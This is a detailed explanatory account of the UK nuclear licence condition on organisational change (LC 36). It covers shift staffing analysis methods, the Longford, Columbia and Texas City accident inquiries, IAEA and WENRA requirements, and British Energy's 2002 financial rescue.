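The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) described the new condition in the footnote as covering changes to "organisational structure and resources which may affect safety". This closely matches the text in HSE's *Nuclear Site Licence Conditions*, updated in May 2009, so HSE had probably changed little or nothing of substance in between. The 2009 condition was titled "Control of organisational change" and had five paragraphs, which correspond to paragraphs 2 to 6 of the present version.

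HSE explained in a note beneath the text that licensees had been restructuring and adopting new ways of working, including greater use of contractors, and that such changes could harm safety if badly conceived or carried out. The condition was meant to make licensees assess the safety implications before making a change. HSE attached it to all nuclear site licences, not only British Energy's.

British Energy already had a change procedure, but no licence condition dealt specifically with whether managers followed it. LC 36 required the licensee to "make and implement" adequate arrangements, so a manager who signed the justification for a departure after the person had left could put the company in breach of its licence, which is a criminal offence. The NII had used audit recommendations to halt the job cuts, but under LC 36 it could issue a binding direction.

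In its note, HSE claimed a power to prevent a significant change from starting until it was satisfied about safety, but the condition itself only allowed HSE to halt a change. The claim is correct only where the licensee's own procedure gives HSE that power, known as a derived power. HSE observed in the same document that many licensees had written such powers into their arrangements.

HSE applied similar reasoning to contractors. *The United Kingdom's National Report* (2001), which HSE prepared for an international safety review, states that HSE wanted reassurance that a licensee would treat a decision to drop a contractor with key skills like a decision about its own employees. The report also states that the use of contractors had not so far caused "major difficulties to licence compliance" at nuclear power stations. That summary is generous given the British Energy audit, although it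 may be accurate in a narrow sense, because no licence condition covered organisational change when the company made its cuts.

### When the duty to provide resources arrived

The original condition, LC 36, had a significant gap because it controlled only organisational changes. The inspectors' main complaint about British Energy was that it had never established how many people it needed or what skills they should have. An understaffed company could follow a sound change procedure and remain understaffed. HSE expected adequate staff in the management prospectus that each licensee had to produce, but LC 36 did not require them.

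The May 2009 text of the condition still did not require the licensee to provide and maintain adequate financial and human resources. The regulator had added this duty by 2017, when it appeared in ONR's handbook as the first of the condition's six paragraphs. The old first paragraph became the second and gained the words "without prejudice to the requirements of paragraph 1". ONR, which became the statutory regulator in 2014, also replaced HSE as the authority named in the condition. The wording has not changed since 2017.

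For at least its first nine years, LC 36 covered only organisational change. An inspector who thought a site had too few engineers could use it to challenge the next staff cut, but had to find grounds elsewhere in the licence to demand more staff.

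## Working out how many people a shift needs, from 2001

British Energy had cut staff without knowing how many people it needed, and HSE left each licensee to work that out. It is hard to work out how many engineers a technical centre needs, because the harm from losing one may take years to appear. The number needed on the shift that runs the plant is easier to work out, because the licensee can list what the crew would have to do in an emergency and check whether there are enough people to do it.

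Minimum staffing is the smallest number and mix of people who must be present on a shift to run the plant and respond to faults and emergencies. Some countries, including the United States, set minimum numbers of control room operators by regulation, but a UK licensee has to justify its own minimum.

### Counting people at the worst moment

The licensee starts with the faults and emergencies in its safety case and picks those that would place the heaviest demands on the crew. ONR's current guide for inspectors, *Staffing Levels and Task Organisation* (2023), warns that the most serious fault is not necessarily the most demanding. A crew may have to make more decisions during a lesser fault that has no procedure than during a major fault that has a clear one.

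For each scenario, analysts list every action, when it must start, how long it takes, where it happens and what skill it requires. They then put the actions on a timeline and count the people needed at each moment. The count must include people who supervise, make telephone calls or carry out emergency duties. ONR expects it to cover storekeepers, radiation protection technicians, maintenance staff, managers and engineers if the scenario involves them.

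This example is invented and much simplified. A reactor has shut down automatically at night after losing its electricity supply from the grid, and one of its back-up diesel generators has failed to start. Each task needs one person. Times are in minutes after the shutdown and include walking.

| Task | Start | End | Place | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervise the response | 0 | 60 | Control room | Shift supervisor |
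| Control reactor cooling | 0 | 60 | Control room | Reactor operator |
| Restore electrical supplies from the panel | 0 | 25 | Control room | Second control room operator |
| Alert emergency services and call in staff | 10 | 25 | Control room | Trained communicator |
| Start the failed diesel by hand | 10 | 30 | Diesel house | Field operator |
| Open a cooling valve by hand | 15 | 30 | Pump house | Field operator |
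| Monitor radiation beside the valve | 15 | 30 | Pump house | Radiation technician |
| Refill a water tank | 35 | 55 | Tank yard | Field operator |

A crew of five is two people short between minutes 15 and 25, when seven of these tasks overlap. This is true even though the tasks add up to only 230 minutes of work in the first hour, or just under four people's time.

Average workload can mislead even with a safety margin. Some analysts treat a crew as adequately staffed if its members are busy 50% to 80% of the time, and the crew of five would pass at 77%. ONR tells inspectors that such ranges have no empirical basis, and that less than 50% may be more reasonable for a task that requires constant vigilance. It expects licensees to examine peak as well as total demand.

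The licensee could solve the problem by employing two more people on the shift. It could also fit a motor to the valve so that control room staff could open it, which would remove two tasks from the pump house and bring the peak down to five.

Suppose the licensee instead chooses a crew of seven, including two field operators, and one of them goes home ill. The safety case requires the valve to be open by minute 40 and the diesel to be running by minute 45. Whichever job the remaining field operator does first, the other job will finish five minutes late. The second control room operator is free at minute 25 and, if qualified for field work, could open the valve by minute 40 with no time to spare. That would leave one operator at the controls.

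If the loss of grid supply also affects a second reactor on the site, one supervisor and one communicator might be able to serve both. The other five tasks at the peak would double, so the site would need 12 people. A licensee that had planned to borrow field operators from the second reactor could not do so, because they would be busy there.

Staff at home can't help with this peak, because the first call goes out at minute 10 and even someone who lives 20 minutes away would arrive after it. The licensee therefore needs rules for an unexpected absence, such as keeping a member of the previous shift on site until a replacement arrives, and stopping certain operations if nobody can come. ONR asks inspectors to look for evidence that managers call people in quickly and investigate the causes if a site repeatedly falls below its minimum.

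### The method HSE published in 2001

The nuclear inspectorate was one part of HSE. Another part, which regulated chemical plants, had noticed that companies were reducing their operating teams and wanted a practical way to judge whether the cuts were safe. It commissioned the consultancy Entec to develop one. Brabazon and Conlin (2001) set out the method in *Assessing the safety of staffing arrangements for process operations*, which HSE published as Contract Research Report 348.

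Brabazon and Conlin found little evidence in accident reports that low staffing had caused accidents. Investigators usually blamed equipment, procedures or operator error, although they often mentioned heavy workloads and floods of alarms. Brabazon and Conlin suspected, plausibly, that investigators had taken the number of staff as given and looked for causes elsewhere. The lack of evidence meant that they could not test their method against a record of accidents at understaffed plants.

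The method has two parts. The first, the physical assessment, tests whether a crew could detect a dangerous event, diagnose it and bring the plant to a safe state in time. Assessors choose three kinds of scenario: the worst accidents, which would require the off-site emergency plan; events that would escalate unless somebody intervened; and lesser events that would still give the crew a lot of work. For each scenario, they record who is on duty, where those people are at the start and what determines the time available. They may repeat this for nights and weekends.

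The assessors then take each scenario through up to eight "trees" of questions. The first question in the first tree is whether someone is always in the control room. If not, the assessors compare the operator's longest absence with the shortest time in which the scenario could become unrecoverable. If the absence is longer, they ask how an alarm would reach the operator, how reliable that route is and whether there is a back-up. The arrangement fails if there is no satisfactory answer. Other trees cover distractions, missing information, broken communication links and helpers held up elsewhere.

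The second part uses eleven graded scales, called ladders, to assess matters that a timeline leaves out, such as teamworking, fatigue, training and the management of change. At the bottom of the training ladder, operators learn informally from colleagues, with no structured programme. Higher up, all operators get regular refresher training on major hazards. At the top, the company checks every change in process, procedure or staffing for its effect on training and reviews the result. A plant's grade is the rung just below the first one it does not fully meet, even if it meets higher ones. Each ladder has a line below which the arrangements are unacceptable.

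One ladder concerns operators' willingness to act. Brabazon and Conlin had heard of operators who were reluctant to shut a plant down because product would be lost, or to burn off gas because they might be reprimanded for breaking environmental limits. They found no published research on this and included the ladder because of these anecdotes. Willingness to act matters for staffing because an extra operator helps little if the whole crew is waiting for permission.

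Some companies wanted an overall score, but Brabazon and Conlin refused to provide one because a good result in one area could hide a poor result in another. Assessors can use the method to test a proposed crew, but not to calculate the right number of staff. If the crew fails, the company may be able to redistribute tasks or improve equipment instead of adding people.

To assess a staff cut, the company first grades its existing arrangements, then grades the proposed ones and revises the plan until no grade is lower than before. It repeats the assessment within six months of the change. This is close to what LC 36 requires of nuclear licensees, but a plant that was already understaffed can keep the same grade. The company must therefore also check its arrangements against the line on each ladder and the fail points in the trees.

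Entec tried the method at two chemical companies, spending four days on each case study. At one site, an operator ran a control room alone and was often outside. The assessors asked what would happen if a contractor caused a toxic gas leak and went to look for the operator instead of calling site security. The delay could have let the leak spread beyond the site. Two contractors gave the right answer when questioned, but the company still decided to put up a reminder and add the question to its weekly audits.

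The trials showed that operators could follow the questions and that the answers were useful, but the trials covered only a few scenarios and did not show that plants that pass cope better in emergencies. Brabazon and Conlin judged the method resistant to manipulation, but some of the managers who discussed it at a seminar in September 2000 found it very subjective and dependent on the auditor.

Other organisations nevertheless adopted the method. *Assessing Longford Gas Plant 1 Staffing Arrangements* (Conlin and O'Meara, 2004) described its use at a gas plant, and the Energy Institute's *Safe staffing arrangements* (2004) extended it to automated plant. HSE's *Human factors* web page on staffing lists the 2001 report as essential guidance for use before and after a staffing change. ONR now includes the method among the ways a nuclear licensee can test its minimum crew.

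### Testing the answer

ONR does not prescribe a single method for working out how many people a shift needs. It accepts that some licensees will copy the staffing of an earlier plant, provided they justify the choice and deal with any differences between the two plants. Roles that matter greatly to safety may still need formal analysis.

ONR expects the licensee to validate the result, whatever method it uses. The minimum crew must be able to carry out the procedures in time, stabilise the plant, communicate and keep track of what is happening, with a manageable physical and mental workload. The evidence can come from table-top walk-throughs, simulators, computer models of human performance, emergency exercises, trials before a plant starts up, or experience at similar plants.

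At least one substantial experiment has examined crew size. Hallbert, Sebok and Morisseau (2000), in *A Study of Control Room Staffing Levels for Advanced Reactors*, tested eight crews from the Loviisa nuclear station in Finland. Four crews used a conventional control room simulator at Loviisa. The other four used a compact, computerised simulator at Halden in Norway that represented an advanced plant with passive safety systems, which need little or no action by operators. The full crew had four people. The reduced crew had three in the conventional control room and two in the advanced one.

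Each crew faced five simulated accidents lasting one to two and a half hours. Three had clear symptoms and the crew could follow procedures, while the other two had hidden or misleading symptoms or made the procedures harder to use. The researchers froze the simulator at intervals to question the operators about the state of the plant and their workload. They also measured how quickly the operators started critical tasks.

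Full crews performed better than reduced crews in the conventional control room, but reduced crews performed better in the advanced one. Across both settings, full crews were better at cooling and stabilising the plant. Reduced crews had a higher workload and dropped tasks they did not regard as critical, but completed the critical tasks about as well as full crews. Most of the extra work fell on the supervisor. In the two-person crews, the supervisor was also one of the operators and had a much higher workload than anyone else.

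This is useful evidence against a universal minimum, because reducing the crew had different effects in different control rooms. It is weaker evidence about how many people a particular plant needs. There were only four crews in each setting, they all came from one station, and the size of the reduced crew differed between the two control rooms. Brabazon and Conlin, whose literature review drew on this research programme, wrote that simulator research had demonstrated that a small enough team loses control. Hallbert and colleagues' main findings are milder, with a smaller crew keeping up with the critical tasks by giving up others. A licensee that relies on a reduced crew should therefore know which tasks the crew would give up, and whether any of them matter later in the accident.

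A timeline from one station's walk-through is also a poor justification for another station's crew, unless both would respond to the fault in the same way. NRC's *Issue 175*, a summary of work by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, records that stations with reactors from similar suppliers made significantly different decisions when they walked through the same kinds of scenario, so their crews had very different work to do, both in the control room and out on the plant.

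A successful exercise shows only that one crew managed one scenario on one occasion. The participants usually know that it is an exercise, may have rested beforehand and are not afraid for their families. Managers can also choose a strong team or hold the exercise in the daytime, when specialists are in the building. A failed exercise is more informative than a successful one. For the physical assessment, Brabazon and Conlin recommended including inexperienced operators and people from different shifts. They also warned assessors against overconfidence, because a human failure rate of one in 1,000 or less would be exceptional on a complex task.

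### Doubled roles and tired people

A licensee can reduce its minimum crew by training people to do more than one job. ONR distinguishes between adding small tasks to someone's main trade, as when a mechanical engineer learns to disconnect a motor, and training someone fully in two trades. Both can save time on an ordinary day, but in an emergency a person with two qualifications can be in only one place, so the licensee has to count people, not qualifications, in the timeline. The safety case may also assume that one person checks another's work, and that check is lost if the same person holds both roles.

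Fatigue reduces what each crew member can do. ONR advises against scheduled shifts longer than 12 hours, including the handover. According to a US regulatory document it cites, longer hours can more than double or triple the probability of human error. ONR also recommends a limit of three consecutive night shifts, at least 11 hours between shifts, and about 48 hours off after two or more nights. Where practicable, licensees should avoid planning safety-critical work between 2am and 6am. An accident can still happen during those hours, so the timings in a staffing analysis have to be realistic for a tired crew.

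These limits also affect the rules for absence. Keeping someone on after a 12-hour shift restores the headcount immediately but leaves the site relying on a tired person. If managers do this often, the workforce is probably too small. ONR treats high overtime as a possible sign of this, and expects licensees to assess changes to shift patterns under LC 36 where appropriate.

### Several reactors at once: Fukushima, 2011

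In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off almost all power at Fukushima Daiichi, a Japanese nuclear station with six reactors. Fuel melted in the three that had been running. Crews worked on several damaged reactors at once, often in darkness and without working instruments. Debris, explosions and radiation made equipment hard to reach, and exhausted staff had to keep working for days.

The accident undermined three assumptions that can make a shift look larger than it is. A licensee may count on help from the neighbouring reactor's crew, but a flood or earthquake can hit both reactors at once. It may measure walking times on a clear, well-lit site. It may also analyse the first few hours assuming that fresh staff will then arrive, although the same disaster could block the roads. If an emergency lasts for days, even two people per position would have to alternate 12-hour shifts without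 a day off. The 12 positions in the two-reactor example would then need 24 people, all of them on the site or able to reach it.

It is hard to tell from ONR's staffing guide how far Fukushima changed minimum staffing at British sites. ONR names Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the Texas City refinery and the Challenger space shuttle as disasters to which poor staffing or organisation contributed, but does not mention Fukushima. It does ask whether a licensee has considered the emergency workload of staff shared between reactors. ONR's wider principles, summarised in *Function and content of the Nuclear Baseline* (2025), also require the accident management strategy to identify the number and skills of the operators and other site staff needed for each type of accident.

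### Why a full shift is not a full organisation

Minimum staffing is the number of people who must be present at a given moment. A licensee must employ more people than this, since covering one position day and night takes several people once managers allow for leave, training and sickness. Licensees work out the larger number as part of the nuclear baseline, which also covers posts that would not appear in an emergency timeline, such as those of people who write safety documents, oversee contractors or advise the board. ONR does not expect a detailed task analysis for every activity in the baseline, because this would be impracticable.

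A station can therefore have a full crew on every shift and still lack the specialist support at issue in the Sizewell B dispute.

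## International guidance and the accidents behind it, from 2001

Specialist support, the issue at Sizewell B, also featured in the inquiries into three disasters outside the nuclear industry: an explosion at Esso's Longford gas plant in 1998, the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 and an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005. All three organisations had reorganised or cut costs in the preceding years. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body that sets nuclear safety standards, published its first guidance on the subject in 2001, so only Longford came early enough to inform it. Columbia and Texas City supplied evidence for rules that nuclear regulators had already begun to write.

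### Longford: engineers moved to head office

On 25 September 1998 an oil system failed at the Longford plant, in the Australian state of Victoria. A metal heat exchanger became so cold that it turned brittle. When operators let warm oil back in, the metal fractured and released gas, which exploded. The explosion killed two workers and injured eight, and the state lost its gas supply for two weeks.

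According to the Energy Institute's *Managing major accident hazard risks (people, plant and environment) during organisational change* (2020), Esso had cut supervisors and associated staff at the plant from 25 to 17 between 1993 and 1998, and maintenance staff from 67 to 58. It had also moved all the plant's engineers to Melbourne, which left the operators without their expertise and meant the engineers knew less about the plant's daily operation. Head office encouraged the plant to carry out a systematic hazard study but did not insist, and the plant put it off indefinitely.

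*The Esso Longford gas plant accident* (Dawson, 1999) reported the findings of a Royal Commission, which established that Esso had broken its own rules. Moving the engineers was a permanent change that required a risk assessment under company policy, but the commission found that Esso had moved them "without any such assessment ever taking place" (quoted by the World Socialist Web Site, 1999). According to *Organisational Change Management* (Tait and Whitehead, 2017), the inquiry blamed the explosion mainly on operators' and supervisors' lack of knowledge and poor training.

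The commission was much less sure that moving the engineers had helped cause the accident. It called the link "hard to evaluate" and said only that an assessment might have exposed weaknesses in operators' knowledge, training, communications and procedures. Some later accounts are less careful. Tait and Whitehead call the move a possible contributing factor in their summary, but write in the body of the paper that it helped expose the plant to an unacceptable level of risk. The commission's findings are a good reason to assess such moves beforehand, but they do not show that engineers on site would have prevented the explosion.

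### Columbia: a safety organisation paid by the programme it checked

Foam from Columbia's external fuel tank struck the shuttle during launch, and the damaged craft broke up on its return to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. Managers at NASA, the US space agency, had decided that the strike was a maintenance problem before anyone analysed it. In a chapter on the organisational causes, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) examines why the agency's safety staff had not challenged this view.

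Part of the explanation was that NASA's programmes bought safety services from the agency's space centres, so the shuttle programme paid the experts who oversaw it and decided how much oversight it needed. The programme manager, who was responsible for overall shuttle safety, had a safety staff of one. An official at the Johnson Space Center represented the centre, the programme and headquarters at the same time, and in one pre-launch review he had to assess his own activities. Government auditors had criticised the funding arrangement in 1990, but NASA kept it.

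NASA had also cut its workforce and, from 1996, handed shuttle operations to a single main contractor. Experienced engineers changed jobs, and less experienced ones took over management roles. The programme cut its mandatory inspection points by more than half. In November 1996 an advisory panel concluded that this streamlining had not created unacceptable risks. Three years later, after several close calls, another team found that the desire to reduce costs was eroding the programme's ability to manage risk. The panel had reviewed the contract while NASA was still putting it into effect, too early to judge losses that take years to appear.

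The Columbia Accident Investigation Board documented the funding, the overlapping roles and chronic understaffing. It judged that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam did. It wrote more cautiously that managers "might" have appreciated the threat more fully if they had followed sound safety principles. Extra staff alone would probably not have been enough, because the existing safety staff had often accepted critical risks without analysis, even when they had the tools to analyse them.

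The investigators therefore wanted an independent authority over technical and safety requirements. They cited the US Navy's reactor and submarine programmes and the Aerospace Corporation, which independently verifies launches for the US Air Force. The launches it verified had a failure rate of 2.9%, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. This is weak evidence that independent verification reduces failures, since the rockets and payloads may also have differed.

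### Texas City: budget cuts and a reassuring injury rate

On 23 March 2005 workers restarting a unit at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a tower. Flammable liquid and vapour escaped through a stack that was open to the air, and the vapour exploded. The explosion killed 15 people and injured about 180. All the dead were in or near trailers that BP had placed as close as 121 feet to the equipment.

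The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial chemical accidents, traced much of the background to BP's merger with Amoco. BP disbanded Amoco's central group for process safety (the prevention of major fires, explosions and toxic releases) and passed most of its work to business units. From 2001 to 2004, the refinery's process safety staff served several sites and did not report directly to the head of the refinery. Nine managers had run the refinery since 1997.

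BP told the refinery to cut costs by 25% in 1999 and set another 25% cut for 2005. When the refinery's head objected to the second cut, BP restored less than half of it. BP's training department shrank from 28 trainers in 1998 to eight in 2004. Meanwhile, the refinery's rate of recorded injuries was a third of the industry average. Injury rates mostly reflect common accidents such as falls, so they gave managers little warning of a rare explosion. Other warnings were available, including a prediction in a 2005 safety plan that someone would probably be killed at the refinery within 12 to 18 months.

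BP's policy required managers to assess organisational changes. They discussed changes informally but generally skipped the formal process. They did carry out a formal assessment before giving control room operators extra duties, but did not act on it effectively.

The investigators listed two relevant root causes: senior executives had not made sure that anyone evaluated major organisational changes, and budget cuts had impaired process safety. The evidence about budgets is fairly strong, because a BP study in 2002 had already linked the refinery's poor condition to a decade of reduced maintenance spending. The evidence about reorganisations is weaker and rests partly on general observations about mergers by Jack Philley, a process safety specialist. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board inferred that reviewing the changes would have made the disaster "less likely". That is reasonable only if BP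 would have acted on the reviews, and its record with the operators' duties gives reason to doubt that it would have.

### From advice to requirements at the IAEA

The nuclear industry had its own example by the time the IAEA took up the subject. In September 1999, workers at a uranium processing plant in Tokaimura, Japan, poured several times the permitted amount of enriched uranium solution into a tank and started a nuclear chain reaction. Tait and Whitehead report that the company had restructured a year earlier under severe commercial pressure. This increased the crew's workload and introduced night shifts, and the crew then lost its most experienced member through ill health.

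The IAEA's 2001 technical document gave advice on managing change in nuclear utilities. In 2003 its safety advisory group published further advice in INSAG-18, *Managing Change in the Nuclear Industry*. This covers how change can threaten high standards of safety, how it affects individual employees as well as the organisation, and what companies can do to control the threat while still benefiting from the change.

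The IAEA later included organisational change in its safety requirements. GSR Part 2 (2016), on leadership and management for safety, requires a company's management system to identify organisational changes that could have significant implications for safety and to ensure that they are analysed. Planned reviews of the management system must take account of changes in the organisation.

SSR-2/2, the requirements for running nuclear power stations, is more specific. The operating company must describe every role that is critical for safe operation, set out lines of authority in writing, and analyse proposed organisational changes "in advance" if they might matter for safety. A justification signed after someone has left, as happened at British Energy, would not meet this requirement. The accompanying guide, SSG-72, covers how to structure the operating company.

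The passages on organisational change that ONR cites to its inspectors make the operating company responsible for the analysis. Unlike LC 36, they do not provide for a regulator to halt a change.

### What the European regulators added

The Western European Nuclear Regulators Association (WENRA) compares national practice with the IAEA standards and publishes "reference levels" that represent good practice among its members. Under the 2020 levels for existing reactors, a licensee must justify and document its organisational structure, and reassess it when making a change that might be significant for safety. It must also analyse "in a systematic and documented way" the number and competence of the staff it needs.

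WENRA also limits how much expertise a licensee can outsource. The licensee must always have enough competent people in house to understand the safety case and the actual design and operation of the plant. It must also have the staff to specify, manage and evaluate safety work done by contractors.

British Energy would have struggled to meet these levels in 1999. But the levels include no staffing numbers, so a national regulator still has to decide whether a licensee's analysis is good enough.

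### Who decides in Britain, the United States, Canada and Sweden

In Britain, the licensee decides whether to make an organisational change, and LC 36 itself does not require ONR's permission beforehand. Some licensees' procedures give ONR a say through derived powers, but ONR describes these as administrative arrangements with "no formal legal basis". ONR expects licensees to assess changes in human resources, finance and procurement that could affect nuclear safety, as well as decisions by a parent company.

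The United States sets some minimum staffing numbers itself. A station with one reactor in operation must have at least two senior operators and two operators on shift, all licensed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The Commission must also consent in writing before a licence, or control of the company holding it, passes to someone else, and it examines the new owner's finances and technical competence. The staffing minimums do not cover engineers or headquarters staff, and a reorganisation under the same owner does not trigger the transfer review.

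In Canada, the licensee uses analysis to work out the minimum staff complement that must be on site at all times. The regulator makes this minimum part of the licence terms, and the licensee needs the regulator's agreement to reduce it. The complement covers people needed for operation and emergencies, so it excludes most engineering and headquarters posts.

Sweden's approach has been closer to LC 36. Under the general safety regulations it adopted in 2008, a licensee had to review the safety of organisational as well as technical changes that could affect the conditions described in its safety report, and notify the regulator before making them. These requirements depended on a change's effect on safety, so they could apply to changes in an engineering department or a head office.

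### Fixed numbers or a duty to justify

A fixed minimum is easy to enforce because an inspector can count the operators in a control room, and managers cannot argue the number down in a bad financial year. A justification is useful only if managers write it honestly and someone competent checks it.

Checking compliance takes a lot of inspectors' time. Between 1995 and March 2005, federal inspectors from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) carried out nine planned comprehensive inspections in the targeted chemical and refining industries, none of them at a refinery. The US Chemical Safety Board found that teams of specialists in the UK spent 80 to 150 days a year on planned inspections of each refinery. A duty to justify staffing would have had little force in the US, because inspectors would rarely have read the justifications.

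The main argument against fixed numbers is that plants differ. The Energy Institute warns companies not to apply a standard staffing model to several sites, because staff experience, local processes and the age and reliability of equipment all affect how many people a site needs. Hallbert and colleagues' simulator results support this. Fixed numbers are also most practical for jobs that somebody must be present to do. A regulator would probably struggle to set a number for graphite specialists, and a company could dismiss all of them without falling below its operator minimum.

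A duty to justify cuts has a weakness when the cuts are to specialists, because the harm may not appear for years. The Energy Institute gives the example of a company that reduces its specialist engineers and discovers the gap two years later, when an infrequent problem arises. It also describes managers who dismiss concerns by demanding unrealistically strong evidence of harm soon after a change. A duty to justify helps here if the person proposing the cut has to show that it is safe, rather than colleagues having to prove that it is dangerous.

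The two approaches can and probably should be combined. Canada's minimum complement is a good model for shift staffing, where a number is meaningful and easy to check. For engineers, safety assessors and headquarters staff, a duty like LC 36 is more workable.

### Britain's other hazardous industries

HSE's guidance for other major-hazard industries is an information sheet from 2003 known as CHIS7. Braben and Morris (2019), in *Organisational Change*, summarise its three steps:

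1. The company gets organised by making senior managers accountable, writing a clear procedure and involving the people affected.
2. It identifies all the changes and assesses their risks, including the effects on competence and workload, and tests the new arrangements against scenarios. The assessment covers the transition as well as the final structure.
3. It provides enough resources to make the change safely, monitors the risks during the change and checks performance afterwards.

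A nuclear licensee would recognise most of this, but the legal duties behind it are different. Tait and Whitehead compared them in 2017:

| Sector | What the rules require for an organisational change |
|---|---|
| Offshore oil and gas | Revise the safety case if the change is significant |
| Chemical and fuel sites under the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations (COMAH) | Consider the effect on the safety management system and, at the most hazardous sites, revise the safety report |
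| Main-line railways | Apply a mandatory risk assessment method if the change is significant, and otherwise record why it is not |
| Nuclear sites | Control, classify and justify any change that may affect safety |

Tait and Whitehead concluded that only nuclear licensees face a strict regulatory framework for organisational change. This is fair for oil platforms and chemical plants, which have no rule specifically about managing such a change, but it understates the railway rules. A railway company has to consider how bad a failure could be, how new and complex the change is, and whether the company can monitor and reverse the change. It must also take account of recent changes that it judged insignificant individually, which makes it harder to avoid scrutiny by splitting a large change into small ones.

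American chemical companies had even less of a duty to manage organisational change. OSHA's 1992 process safety standard required them to manage changes to chemicals, technology, equipment, procedures and facilities, but not to staffing or structure. In a 2002 survey, only 44% of chemical processing companies included organisational change in their procedures for managing change. After Texas City, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board recommended extending the standard to cover mergers, reorganisations, budget cuts and changes in the number or experience of staff.

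A chemical works in Lincolnshire shows what can happen to guidance when no specific rule backs it. Braben and Morris worked for its owner, the pigment manufacturer Cristal, when it redesigned its procedure for organisational change. The site had about 330 employees and was in the more hazardous of the two COMAH tiers. In 2007 it adopted a procedure based on HSE's sheet, but forms went missing as managers passed them around. Other staff could see the electronic version introduced in 2012, so managers were wary of what they wrote. A simplified version in 2015 came with little guidance or training, and managers filled in the form after the change or not at all.

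From 2016 Cristal required every organisational change at the site, even moving one worker to another shift, to begin with 12 screening questions. These included whether the change affected a safety-critical role, emergency response or any unique knowledge within the company. A "yes" to any question led to a fuller assessment. Cristal introduced this requirement partly to meet HSE's guidance, nine years after its first procedure, which had not covered every change.

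## British Energy's financial crisis and the EDF takeover, 2002 to 2009

In September 2002 British Energy told the government it could no longer be sure of paying its debts. The company was probably still working through the recommendations of the 1999 audit. LC 36, then about three years old, controlled changes to a licensee's staff and structure but did not require the licensee to have enough money. The government kept British Energy in business, and in January 2009 the French state-owned power company Électricité de France (EDF) took it over.

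### How the company ran out of money

British Energy's income depended on the wholesale price of electricity, but many of its costs did not. It paid BNFL about £400 million a year for fuel and for dealing with spent fuel, roughly a third of its total costs. Under contracts agreed in 1997, these payments rose with retail prices even if electricity became cheaper.

Electricity prices then fell by about 40%. The Department of Trade and Industry had expected a fall of at least 10% to 15%, which British Energy could have survived. The National Audit Office, which audits government spending, reported to Parliament in *Risk Management* (2004) that new gas-fired stations had added capacity and that suppliers competing for household customers were bargaining harder. In March 2001 new trading rules also ended the payments that generators received for being available.

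Rival generators owned retail businesses, and household prices held up. British Energy bought a small retailer in Wales in 1999 but sold it the next year after failing to find a second. It also paid £650 million for a coal-fired station when such stations were at their most expensive, and by 2002 it had halved the station's value in its accounts.

British Energy was not short of money in 1999, when the NII's audit found that it had too few engineers. That year it paid its shareholders a special dividend of £432 million. In May 2002 it announced a further dividend of £31 million because the directors feared that a cut would bring down the share price. The announcement misled the Department, which had heard the company's warnings since the spring of 2000 but reasoned that a company in real trouble would save its cash. The Department's advisers did not see the internal accounts until early 2002,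 when British Energy invited them to look. In April they warned that the company would have serious difficulty refinancing its debts within six to nine months.

British Energy's $400 million bond sale failed in the summer of 2002, a vibration problem shut down Torness in August, and talks with BNFL about cheaper contracts broke down on 4 September. The company had only £78 million in cash at the end of August. Its banks had committed another £610 million, but the directors doubted that the company could repay it and thought that borrowing it might be unlawful. They asked the government for help on 5 September.

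### The rescue and its terms

The Department did not normally rescue failing companies. It made an exception for British Energy because the grid operator warned that, without the company's stations in England and Wales, demand would exceed supply by 20% by January 2003. Closing the stations would also have left a hazard. Capacity to take their spent fuel was limited, so some reactors would have stayed fuelled for years and needed people to keep them cool and under control.

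*The restructuring of British Energy* (National Audit Office, 2006) reports that the NII had already told the Department it might be unable to regulate an insolvent British Energy effectively. The company would still have held its licences, but an administrator would have run it for the benefit of the creditors, with no overriding duty to protect health and safety. The NII doubted that there would be money for the changes its inspectors required, and feared that skilled staff would leave because of the uncertainty. During 2002 it worked with the Department on plans to keep the stations safe if the company became insolvent.

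The rescue took more than two years:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 9 September 2002 | The Department provides credit of up to £410 million |
| 26 September 2002 | The Department raises the limit to £650 million |
| 28 November 2002 | The Department backs British Energy's restructuring plan |
| 14 February 2003 | British Energy sells its stake in Canadian reactors for £275 million |
| 1 October 2003 | The company, its main creditors and the Department sign the restructuring agreements |
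| December 2003 | British Energy sells its half of an American reactor company for £148 million and repays the credit with interest |
| 22 September 2004 | The European Commission approves the state aid |
| 14 January 2005 | A Scottish court gives the final approval |

The main creditors gave up their claims in return for new bonds and 97.5% of the shares. The Department took over the cost of the existing spent fuel contracts and agreed to cover any shortfall in a fund for decommissioning and other nuclear waste. British Energy agreed to pay this fund £20 million a year, plus 65% of its spare cash (the "cash sweep").

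In March 2004 the Department estimated the net cost to the taxpayer at £2.84 billion. By February 2006 the National Audit Office estimated a net gain of £2.71 billion, because electricity prices and the company's shares had risen sharply. The change shows how much the company's finances still depended on electricity prices, which it did not control.

Two of the terms, neither of which had an equivalent in LC 36, gave British Energy financial reasons to protect safety. The company had to build up a cash reserve, initially £490 million, before it could pay dividends or the cash sweep. If it breached its site licence and this raised the eventual clean-up costs above a threshold, it had to pay the increase itself.

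The rescue also brought the kind of changes that LC 36 was meant to control. British Energy sold its head office in Livingston and expected to save £9 million a year in administrative costs. By September 2004, every executive director who had been on the board during the crisis had left. These changes were not necessarily harmful, and new directors may have been overdue, but the company had to assess the safety effects of replacing its executive directors while it was trying to survive.

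### Whether safety held during the crisis

The National Audit Office was examining finances, so its reports are little help on whether British Energy kept enough safety staff. The Health and Safety Executive's *The United Kingdom's Third National Report on Compliance with the Convention* (2004), written for an international review, describes regular inspections of licensees' resources, some by human factors specialists. It states that LC 36 "is used to ensure that adequate resources are maintained" at stations approaching closure. LC 36 then covered only organisational change, so this was a generous interpretation of the condition.

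There is better evidence that the NII kept enforcing standards on the plant:

- **Dungeness B, January 2002.** Two leaks in the water spray system that protects safety equipment from fire led to a shutdown of the reactors. The NII formally directed the company to reassess the system's safety.
- **Heysham 1, October 2003.** A cast iron pipe in the essential cooling water system failed and flooded part of the turbine hall basement. The NII would not let the reactor run until it was satisfied that this was safe.
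- **Heysham 1, March 2004.** A refuelling machine moved when it should have been locked in place, and cut through a shield plug. The NII prevented the company from using the machine again until inspectors had assessed a revised safety case.

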